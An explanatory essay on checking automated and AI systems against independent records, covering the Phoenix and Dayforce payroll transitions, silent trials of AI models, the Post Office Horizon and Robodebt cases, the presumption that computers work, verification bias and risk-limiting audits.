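The longer two thermometers stand side by side, the more precisely the service knows the average difference between them. Extra days help less than one might expect, because a sunny spell can last a week and produce nearly the same difference every day. The usual approximation is:

standard error = s / √n_eff, where n_eff = n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here s is the standard deviation of the daily differences, a measure of how much they vary, and n is the number of days. The correlation ρ between each day's difference and the previous day's is 0 if the two are unrelated and approaches 1 if they are nearly identical. The effective number, n_eff, is how many unrelated days would give the same precision.

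For example, if s = 0.5°C and ρ = 0.5, every three days count as one, so a year has about 122 effective days. Dividing 0.5°C by the square root of 122 gives about 0.045°C, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about ±0.09°C.

| Overlap | Effective days | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 | ±0.31°C |
| 90 days | 30 | ±0.18°C |
| 1 year | 122 | ±0.09°C |
| 2 years | 243 | ±0.06°C |

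The service could not reliably detect a bias of 0.2°C from 30 days of side-by-side readings. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many days, so a second year of readings narrows it much less than the first.

The short overlap also covers only one season, a problem the formula doesn't account for. If the instruments agree in January and differ by 0.8°C in July, the average difference over the year may be about 0.4°C. A test in January would find a difference of roughly zero, and its margin of error would not reflect the larger difference in summer.

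The same two problems arise in payroll. Most employees earn the same amount every fortnight, so if the new system pays a clerk correctly in March, paying her correctly again in April adds very little evidence that it works. Testing more employees and more kinds of event provides better evidence than repeating the same runs. Some events happen only at certain times of year, such as annual tax adjustments, or only after a new wage agreement, such as back pay. A test lasting two pay periods might include none of them.

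### Phoenix: the test that Canada dropped

In 2016 the Canadian government replaced its 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix, which had to pay 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how the department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, dropped one check after another.

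The problems began with a budget shortfall. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, said the system would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives running the project deferred or removed more than 100 pay functions, including back pay, instead of asking for more money. They also decided not to test some of the remaining functions.

The auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions that the department considered necessary for launch. Thirty were missing when departments started using Phoenix. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The department never tested the system as a whole.

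The plan for the Phoenix pay system included a pilot with one department, during which the old system would still have processed everyone's pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable. They kept the launch date, which left no time to run a pilot later.

The government's Treasury Board Secretariat hired the consulting firm Gartner, which warned on 11 February 2016 that the Phoenix pay system might not pay people accurately and on time. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system in parallel. The auditors call parallel operation a "recognized practice" for such a change. The project's executives did not consider the advice before the first 34 departments moved to Phoenix on 24 February. The other 67 followed on 21 April.

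About 30% of the payments issued on 6 April 2016 contained errors. A year later the figure was 51%, and by June 2017 the money owed to employees or by them to the government totalled more than C$520 million.

A parallel run would probably have exposed many of these problems. A month before the launch, departments were reporting that faulty data transfers put hundreds of employees at risk of wrong pay or no pay. Comparing old and new payslips would have shown which employees were affected and that Phoenix could not calculate certain kinds of pay.

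Running both systems side by side might not have revealed the shortage of trained staff. The government had cut about 1,200 pay adviser jobs and set up a new pay centre with 460 advisers. It expected each adviser to handle 200 employees' files, and then 400 once Phoenix was running, but in July 2015 they could manage only about 150 each. A test that compared the two systems' calculations on well-prepared data would not have exposed this shortage, but a live pilot might have. Executives who went ahead despite failed tests might also have ignored a bad comparison, unless someone outside the project had the power to stop the launch.

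### Dayforce: a second attempt

Canada is now replacing Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce, and this time the plan includes comparing the two systems. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* describes what the department learned from an independent review of the Phoenix failure.

| | Phoenix | Dayforce, as planned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
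| Comparison with the old system's pay | Recommended two weeks before launch, not considered | Over several pay periods before launch |
| Pilot | One department, cancelled | Three organisations, starting in 2027 |
| Launch | Two waves in two months | Four waves over several years |
| Way back to the old system | None that would have worked | Rollback plans in preparation |

The first parallel test began on 21 November 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), a quarterly progress report. Staff had loaded employee records from Phoenix into Dayforce and compared the two systems' gross and net pay for the same people and pay periods. A second test, with more employees and more complicated cases, was due to run from 20 April to 30 June 2026.

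The progress report states that the testing "helped confirm Dayforce calculates pay correctly", but it doesn't include the number of employees covered or how often the two systems agreed. A separate report on the first test is due by 31 March 2026. The progress report also lists a first payroll run in Dayforce that gave early information about "required adjustments", so evidently some things didn't work at first. Without a match rate and a list of what caused the differences, outsiders can't judge whether they were trivial.

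Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026) records a staff briefing in March 2026 at which the senior official Alex Benay said the department would set its measures before the next round of tests and publish the accuracy of every test pay run. His colleague Kim Steele said that before launch, the project must show good test results and each department must confirm that it took part in the tests, accepts the results and has trained its staff. She said she would not launch without accurate pay results and a working function for back pay, which Phoenix had lacked.

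Steele also said that the department had not yet set all the pass criteria, although the first comparison had started more than three months earlier. This matters little if the first test was a rehearsal, and its stated aims did include setting up the process and checking that the data was ready. It would be a much more serious problem if the department still had not set all the criteria when the results that decide the launch came in.

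In May 2026 Steele told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that the government would run pay for all of its 400,000-plus employees in both systems and compare the results (*Evidence*, 2026). If it does, this will be one of the largest dual runs anywhere, with enough people to include many rare kinds of pay.

Even so, the comparison will miss some of the most common errors. The government puts the accuracy of Phoenix at 98.8% per pay run in early 2026, so a perfect new system would differ from it in roughly 4,800 of 400,000 payments. But most of the remaining errors come from personnel changes that departments enter late or incorrectly, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for the same hearing. If a manager enters the wrong date for a promotion and staff copy it into Dayforce, both systems will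 calculate the same wrong pay. Someone would have to check the letter offering the promotion to find the mistake.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay at some point in the 2024–25 fiscal year. About two thirds of the errors in the transactions the auditors examined came from data entry. The yearly figure of 29% is roughly consistent with an accuracy of 98.8% per fortnight. If 1.2% of payments were wrong each time and the errors fell on employees at random, about 27% of employees would have at least one error in 26 pay runs. This comparison is rough because the two measures may define errors differently.

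The government is also trying to clear old cases before it moves anyone to Dayforce. In September 2025, the pay centre had more than 233,000 transactions past their deadlines, and two thirds of them were over a year old. The auditors warn that leftover cases could carry existing errors into the new system. Benay aims not to move any department that still has a backlog of unresolved pay, though Steele expects some other data will still need cleaning.

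### Three years less with two systems

In January 2026 the department moved the deadline for getting all departments onto Dayforce from 2034 to 31 March 2031, partly because running two pay systems for years is complicated and expensive.

Pay applications and IT support for current operations cost C$252.5 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year. Three more years at that rate would cost about C$760 million. Stopping early would save less than that, because Phoenix would be paying fewer people each year and some of the money goes to personnel systems, but the amount still helps explain why a government would want to do it.

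However, the two systems would mostly have been paying different people during those three years, with some departments already on Dayforce and the rest waiting on Phoenix, so there would not have been three years of comparison. A department can still compare its pay in both systems before it moves, but it loses time between waves to find a fault, correct it and test again. The auditors list this risk, along with less time to clear old cases and train staff. Hogan (2026), in *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada*, told the committee that the change "significantly shortens the time available" for fixing existing problems.

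There is also a case for moving faster. The supplier could stop supporting Phoenix as early as 2036, so a two-year delay under the old plan would have used up the whole margin. Finishing in 2031 leaves a margin of five years. Running two systems for a long time also creates new errors, for instance when an employee moves between departments that use different systems.

The department's deputy minister, Arianne Reza, told the committee that the government would extend the transition if the new system wasn't working. That promise is most useful if the pass criteria are public and someone outside the project can hold the department to them. The Phoenix executives could cancel the pilot and keep the launch date, and nobody independent was in a position to object.

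### Running an AI system silently

Payroll follows written rules, so a patient adviser with the right documents can work out what an employee should have received. Many AI systems make predictions or judgements for which nobody knows the right answer on the day. Hospitals often begin with a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode:

1. The AI model receives each new case as it arrives, with the same information that staff have at that moment.
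2. The system stores the model's answer with the time and the model version, and hides it from the people who decide the case.
3. Staff decide as they always have.
4. When the outcome is known, researchers compare it with both the model's answer and the staff's decision.

Hiding the model's answer from doctors protects patients from a bad model. It also keeps the comparison fair, because a doctor who has seen the answer may agree with it for that reason alone.

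In 2022 Jethro Kwong and colleagues in Toronto published a silent trial of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. They measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The result fell from 0.90 in earlier tests on stored data to 0.50 on new patients.

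The researchers traced the failure to differences between the old and new data. The infants' ages had shifted, the obstruction was more often on a different side, and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial data. If the hospital had relied on the 0.90 score and used the model straight away, doctors would have received worthless advice about real infants, with no obvious sign of a fault.

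This is one model in one specialty, so we can't infer much about other systems from the size of the drop. But the cause was a change of image format, which can happen whenever a clinic buys a new machine, and tests on stored images can't reveal it.

The comparison is harder when the staff's decisions determine which outcomes become known. If a benefits office investigates only the claims that its caseworkers consider suspicious, it will never learn whether the model was right about the others. To find out, it has to investigate a random share of the claims that only the model flagged, and some that neither the caseworkers nor the model flagged.

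Canada's pay centre would be a suitable place for such a trial. It processed 104,000 transactions between 26 February and 25 March 2026, 25,000 of them through automation, and the department wants AI to do more of this work. Before automating another type of case, the department could run the software on cases that advisers are still processing by hand, without acting on its output, and have a second adviser settle any differences from the documents.

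A silent trial can't show how staff will behave once they see the model's answers. They may trust the model too much, ignore it, or spend the time it saves on harder cases. The organisation needs another test after it starts showing staff the answers, ideally with a small group first. Staff who see the answers no longer decide independently of the model, so nobody can repeat the original comparison unless the organisation keeps a permanent holdout set.

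## Disputes in which the system's own record is the only one left

When the system's own record is the only one left, the outcome of a dispute usually depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose the benefits office has deleted both the rent form and its image, and the claimant's rent is recorded in its file as £135 a week. She says she wrote £185. The office will lose if it must prove that she wrote £135, because its only evidence is the disputed number. But if she must prove that the file is wrong, she will lose unless she kept a copy or can get records from her landlord.

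The burden of proof, or the duty to prove a fact, lies with the prosecution in a criminal trial and with whoever makes the claim in most civil cases. In practice it can shift to the other side. British sub-postmasters and Australians who had received welfare benefits both had to disprove a computer's figures. Neither system used AI, so these cases apply to AI systems only by analogy.

### Balancing a branch before and after Horizon

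A sub-postmaster runs a local branch under a contract with the Post Office. Before the Horizon computer system, sub-postmasters kept their accounts on paper, sometimes with the help of a software package, according to *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019). Peter Fraser, the High Court judge who tried the sub-postmasters' claims, quotes the Post Office's computer expert on why bookkeepers enter every transaction twice. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash rises by £8.40 and its stock falls by the same amount, so the total stays the same. An error in one column changes the total, and the dated entries help to show where the error is.

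The size of the gap is often a clue too. A gap of £27 is divisible by nine, which suggests that someone swapped two digits, for example by writing 158 for 185. A gap of £90 might be a £45 payment entered as a receipt. Books that balance can still be wrong, so someone has to count the cash and stock from time to time. If the count came up short, the sub-postmaster could work back through entries she had made herself.

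Horizon took over this bookkeeping from late 1999, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, describes the routine:

1. The branch starts a trading period of four or five weeks with its cash and stock matching the figures in Horizon.
2. Horizon records every customer transaction and every delivery of cash or stock.
3. At the end of the period, it calculates what the branch should hold.
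4. The sub-postmaster compares this with what is actually there.

A subpostmaster's cash count is independent evidence of what is in the safe, but the figure she compares it with comes from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. If the two differ by £8,000, counting the cash again can't show whether money has gone missing or Horizon's figure is wrong.

In October 2015 a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen stuck, and Horizon recorded the arrival of the money four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist. This error was easy to prove because there was only one pouch of cash, with one barcode. Fujitsu later found 112 duplicate entries of this kind over about five years. A faulty entry for a bill payment would have been harder to prove because there would have been no pouch to check it against.

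### What sub-postmasters could not see

Sub-postmasters could print reports, as well as lists of transactions from recent weeks. The two sides' computer experts agreed that sub-postmasters could explain some shortfalls from these records, but that others were difficult or impossible to trace from the branch. Horizon did not alert sub-postmasters to its faults. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

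Fujitsu kept a fuller record, known as audit data, of what each branch had keyed in. The Post Office could request it, but sub-postmasters had no direct access. Fraser notes that Fujitsu charged for some requests and that the parties disputed whether the charges had discouraged the Post Office from making them.

From 2005, the Post Office's Horizon system had no button for disputing a shortfall. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster had to pay the money or accept it as a debt, and could then only complain to a helpline. If the Post Office suspended her, she lost access to the branch and any records in it.

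The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He had rung the helpline dozens of times. In 2007 the High Court held that because he had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove them wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, could not do that with the papers he had. He lost, and liability for about £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him.

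### How the faults came to light

About 550 sub-postmasters eventually sued together, in a case few individuals could have fought alone. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and blamed the shortfalls on the claimants' carelessness or dishonesty. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters in Parliament, has put the Post Office's spending on defending Horizon at more than £100 million, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

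The decisive evidence came from Fujitsu's own support staff, who had kept a Known Error Log of faults and workarounds, along with thousands of internal reports on individual incidents. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log, but the claimants' expert was eventually able to search it. In December 2019 Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust.

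The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court", according to *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases* by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. In many of these cases the Post Office had never obtained the audit data. The judges also found that it had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and expecting the accused to show otherwise.

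Fujitsu had evidence of the faults all along, but the Post Office failed to examine it or withheld it, so missing records were not the main cause. Some people did try to get rid of records, though. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that he had learned of an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings about problems with Horizon.

The audit data alone would not always have cleared someone, because it came from Horizon and was not an independent record, so it could also contain false entries. But it could show a pattern, such as four identical deliveries within a minute, that an expert could match with a fault recorded in the log.

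### Capture, where the records really were missing

Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting program, is a much better example of lost evidence. According to the CCRC's *Owen, Patricia*, the Post Office designed it to replace manual cash accounts in smaller branches and introduced it in June 1992. Patricia Owen managed a branch near Canterbury that used it. A check in November 1995 found an overclaim in her accounts, and in June 1998 a jury convicted her of five counts of theft, which she had denied. She died in 2003, and her family applied to the CCRC in January 2024, more than 25 years after the trial.

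Capture ran from floppy disks on separate machines, so no company had a central store of every branch's transactions. When Beamish first raised the subject, the Post Office said it had no information about the program, and campaigners had to reconstruct how it worked from material that individuals had kept. The government has since agreed to pay compensation. But in March 2026, as the first Capture case headed for the Court of Appeal, Beamish complained, according to Hansard, that the Post Office had "nothing on it" at first and had now found a reason to oppose the appeal.

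### The presumption that a computer was working

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until fairly recently, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

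The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought that most computer errors were either easy to notice or caused by wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption took its place in 2000. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong. Horizon is hard to reconcile with them, and so is an AI model that turns a rent of £185 into £135, because nobody entered the wrong figure and £135 doesn't look odd.

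A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the other side must then prove that it was working, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). But the organisation that runs the software usually holds the best evidence of a fault, and the defendant may first need to say what the fault was before she can demand that evidence. When peers debated the rule in 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, according to Hansard.

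The best argument for the presumption is that criminal courts would struggle to function without it. Even an ordinary shoplifting trial might use a till receipt, camera footage and text messages, all of which come from computers. If the prosecution had to call a witness to vouch for each machine, defendants with no real doubt about the evidence could delay their trials. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a group of judges and lawyers that writes the rules for criminal courts, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof in every case (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026).

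The government has also argued that a different rule would not have saved the sub-postmasters. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government believes that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption can protect against a party that misleads the court. This is partly right, since the Post Office told courts that Horizon was robust and would probably have signed a certificate saying so. But if it had needed proof before every trial, somebody would have had to ask Fujitsu for it, and a few of those requests might have reached an engineer who knew about the error log.

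Experience with section 69 suggests that such proof can become a formality. In the early 1990s the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills in her shop had been working normally. Section 69 was also still in force when the jury convicted Patricia Owen in 1998.

### Proposals to replace it

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between 21 January and 15 April 2025. It suggested that a reform cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection software, and exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The exclusion would avoid many of the delays that judges fear. The boundary is harder to draw for AI. The reform would not cover a recording of a police interview, but it presumably would cover an AI summary of that recording.

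PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny for software. Regulated devices that follow fixed rules would get the lightest, complex probabilistic systems the heaviest, and partly automated technologies a level in between. The group would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution. The computer scientist Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, wants to reverse the presumption altogether. He expects insurers would then help close the gap between the reliability courts want and what manufacturers provide.

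In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. The legal charity JUSTICE supported it and, in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), gave the arrival of AI and deepfakes in criminal cases as an extra reason. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after a debate and proposed a redrafted one in March. By then almost a year had passed since the call for evidence closed, and the opposition was still asking what had come of it, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, called the new amendment "extremely important". Peers voted on five other amendments that day but not on this one. Hansard also records that Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had left a meeting with Levitt expecting a change to the court rules instead of the law.

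On 1 May the rule committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with those peers. The drafts are narrower than any of the proposals above because they only encourage lawyers to comply with existing conditions. One such condition, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, applies where a computer's statement depends on information that a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. This usefully directs the court to the source record, but it does not cover mistakes the system makes after the information is supplied, such as a model misreading a form.

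The next set of rule changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), was made on 29 June and did not change the part on hearsay, where the committee had placed these drafts.

American judges are considering a different test, proposed federal Rule 707, for machine-generated evidence that would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a human expert had given it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes such evidence as one of two problems that AI creates for the courts, along with fake audio and video. The committee took up the proposal again in May 2026. Under such a test, a party would have to show that a model's method is reliable, and error rates from a retained sample would help show this.

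### Robodebt and the missing payslips

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received benefits. The Royal Commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual totals from employers. The scheme compared the annual total with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits. If the two figures didn't match and the person didn't supply details explaining the difference, the scheme divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the job. If the employer had given dates covering the whole year, it divided the total by 26.

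Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her hours and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the full year. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
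| What averaging assumes she earned | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit according to the average | None claimed | A$425 |
| False debt | None | A$175 |

She reported everything correctly and now has a debt of A$2,275. The method gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

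To clear herself, the student would need payslips or bank statements, perhaps from five years earlier. Some people had thrown theirs away, and some of their employers had closed or would not help. Others never saw the letter because it went to an old address. In each case the department could use the average instead.

Before the scheme, staff commonly treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could use their legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Those records often still existed, since Australian law requires employers to keep them for seven years. The government expected to save money by having benefit recipients find the evidence instead.

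The law had not changed. A debt existed only if the department had overpaid someone, and the department had to prove that it had. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, therefore ruled in 2017 that averages could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped using averages, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other people in the same position could not cite them. In November 2019 the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

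### What keeping the records would have changed

Keeping records would not have changed much by itself for the Horizon defendants, because the most useful records survived. The defendants needed a right to see those records before a guilty plea or a civil judgment. If a branch had held its own complete record of transactions, the sub-postmaster could have looked for entries that matched nothing she had done, but she would still have needed Fujitsu's error log to explain them.

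Keeping independent records would probably have made the most difference in the Capture cases. With the disks, the right version of the program and the branch's paper accounts, an expert could have re-entered the transactions and compared the totals to show a court whether the program produced the shortfall. Nobody can run that test for a branch whose paper accounts no longer exist.

In the Robodebt disputes, payslips would have helped many people, and those who had kept them often got their debts reduced or cancelled. But requiring every benefit recipient to keep payslips for seven years would have been a poor remedy, because it would have left the burden on the people least able to carry it when employers already held the same information. If the department had accepted that it had to prove each debt, even people with no papers would have been protected.

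A benefits office that uses AI could end up in any of these positions. It might also lack the fault records that the Horizon claimants had. Fujitsu's engineers wrote down faults because branches rang in to complain, but a model that misreads a rent figure without flagging it leaves nothing in an error log. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the dispute, so nobody can run it again. The parties would then be arguing about a step that left no record, like the first drafts that police software used to discard.

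Courts have long been willing to assume the worst against a party that withholds the best evidence. In 1722 a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. An office that destroys forms on a published schedule is not withholding evidence in this way, and a court may well decline to hold the missing forms against it. A legislature could still decide that an agency which chooses to keep only its system's output should bear the risk when someone disputes that output.

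A cheaper precaution is to send the claimant an image of her form with the decision letter, next to the figures the model extracted from it. She could compare them while she still remembered what she wrote, and she would have a copy that the office could not delete or alter.

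## How many originals must be kept and checked

An office that can't store every original can still measure how often its system is wrong by keeping and checking a few thousand forms chosen at random, even out of a million. The number it needs depends mainly on how rare an error it wants to detect, and hardly at all on how many forms it has.

### The chance of missing every error

Suppose a fraction p of an office's digital records are wrong. Staff draw one record at random and compare it with the paper. The chance that it is right is 1 − p. If they draw n records, the chance that every one is right, so that they see no sign of a problem, is (1 − p)^n. The office wants this chance to be no higher than some small figure α, such as 5%:

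(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| If this share of records is wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95%, a good shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate.

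Suppose an office has scanned one million forms and kept 3,000 of the originals, chosen at random. Staff compare all 3,000 with their digital records and find no errors. The office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%, since a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. But at a rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 of the million digital records could still be wrong, and the office wouldn't know which ones.

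If staff find three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.1%. The 95% range runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or 200 to 2,900 wrong forms.

The total number of forms doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 originals would be just as informative about 100 million forms. The total matters only in a small archive. If 5 of 5,000 forms are wrong, checking about 2,250 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

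The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, finding no errors in 3,000 forms rules out error rates above about 0.125%, or 1,250 wrong forms per million. An office can measure what share of errors its reviewers notice by adding some records that a colleague has deliberately altered.

### Why checking only what the AI flags hides its misses

Many offices check only the cases their software picks out. Suppose a department uses AI to read 100,000 letters and flag those from people who need urgent help. The AI flags 5,000, and staff who read them confirm that 4,000 are urgent. The department knows that 80% of the flags were right. It may also believe that the AI catches every urgent letter, because every urgent letter it knows about was flagged.

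Staff have to read some of the other 95,000 letters to find missed urgent letters. They draw 1,000 at random and find 10 urgent ones, or 1%, which suggests about 950 in the whole group.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 950 | 94,050 | 95,000 |

The system's *sensitivity*, the share of urgent letters that it flags, is therefore about 4,000 / 4,950, or 81%, and the other 19% of urgent letters went unread.

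This estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 letters. The 95% range for the unflagged group is about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 460 to 1,740 missed letters, which puts the sensitivity between 70% and 90%. If staff read 4,000 unflagged letters and found 40 urgent ones, the range would narrow to about 76% to 85%. Even if they found no urgent letters in 1,000, there could still be about 285 missed letters.

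Statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. It is common in medicine, where doctors often give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction in *Biometrics* in 1983. In its simplest form, it is the calculation above, which takes the rate of illness among checked patients with each test result and applies it to everyone with that result. The correction works only if, among patients with the same result and the same recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to check did not depend on who was ill. A random draw ensures this. If staff choose the unflagged letters that look worrying, they may help more people, but they can't use those letters to estimate the total.

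The same bias affects an office that sends only low-confidence readings to a person. It will miss the software's confident errors, such as a rent of £185 read as £135, so it should also review a random share of the high-confidence readings. Staff can check these against the original form or letter, which the AI's decision doesn't change. If the decision did change the outcome they wanted to measure, they would need a holdout set of cases in which it wasn't applied.

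### How a risk-limiting audit works

The most complete method for checking a computer's result against a sample of paper comes from elections. Academics, above all the Berkeley statistician Philip Stark, devised it, and election officials then tested and adopted it. A *risk-limiting audit* begins with a random sample of ballots and continues until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or people have counted every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

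1. Officials establish that the paper is complete and that nobody has altered, added or removed ballots. They also draw up a *ballot manifest*, a list of every batch and the number of ballots in it.
2. In public, they roll dice to produce a random starting number, or seed. They enter it into a published program that turns it into a long list of ballot numbers. Anyone with the seed can run the program and check the list.
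3. They use the manifest to find each ballot. If three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, ballot number 254 is the 24th in the second batch.
4. People read the ballots and apply a statistical test.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit stops. If it isn't, officials draw more ballots, and may end up counting all of them. A full count that finds a different winner replaces the reported result.

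The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop too early when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 10%, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. This doesn't mean that 10% of audited results are wrong. If the reported result is right and the hand count is accurate, the audit cannot change the result.

### Ballot polling

In a *ballot-polling* audit, officials look only at the votes on the sampled paper ballots, much as a pollster asks people how they voted. They don't need to know how the machine read each one. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates) introduced the test that Stark (2022) describes as the simplest and most widely tried.

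Suppose the reported winner has 55% of the vote and the loser 45%, a margin of 10 percentage points. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (twice 55%) for each ballot that shows a vote for the winner, and by 0.9 (twice 45%) for each vote for the loser. With a 10% risk limit, they stop when the score reaches 10. In general, if s is the winner's reported share and k of the n sampled ballots are for the winner, they stop when:

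(2s)^k × (2(1 − s))^(n − k) ≥ 1/α

If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 10%, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler making fair bets. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10, which is where the 10% limit comes from. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even lower. Auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot without breaking the guarantee. An office that keeps extending an ordinary sample until it likes the answer has no such guarantee.

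When the reported shares are right, the average number of ballots checked is roughly 2 ln(1/α) / m², where m is the margin as a fraction of the votes. If the margin is ten times smaller, the sample has to be a hundred times larger. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives averages of about 470 ballots at a 10% margin and 46,000 at 1%. The number also varies by chance, and at a 1% margin one audit in ten would need more than about 96,000.

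In practice, officials fetch ballots in large rounds, not one at a time. Zagórski and colleagues' test for such rounds roughly halves the size of the first round, compared with applying the BRAVO test only at the end of the round, but officials have to fix the size of every round in advance.

### Ballot comparison

In a *ballot-comparison* audit, officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. This requires checking far fewer ballots, and the formula at the start of this section explains most of the difference.

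Each ballot the machine switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so if the wrong candidate appears to win by a margin m, the machine must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. At a 10% margin, that is 5%, and putting p = 5% and α = 10% into the formula gives a sample of 45 ballots. At a 1% margin, p is 0.5% and the sample is 460 ballots.

Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit gives slightly larger numbers because it also allows for errors in the sample. The audit can stop when:

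n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

Here o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of ballots on which the machine's error favoured the winner by one and two votes respectively, and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers on which it went against the winner by the same amounts. The margin m is now a share of all ballots cast, including those with no valid vote in the contest.

| Ballots needed at a 10% risk limit | Margin of 10% | Margin of 1% |
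|---|---|---|
| Ballot polling, on average | About 470 | About 46,000 |
| Ballot polling, exceeded in one audit in ten | About 970 | About 96,000 |
| Ballot comparison, no errors found | 48 | 480 |
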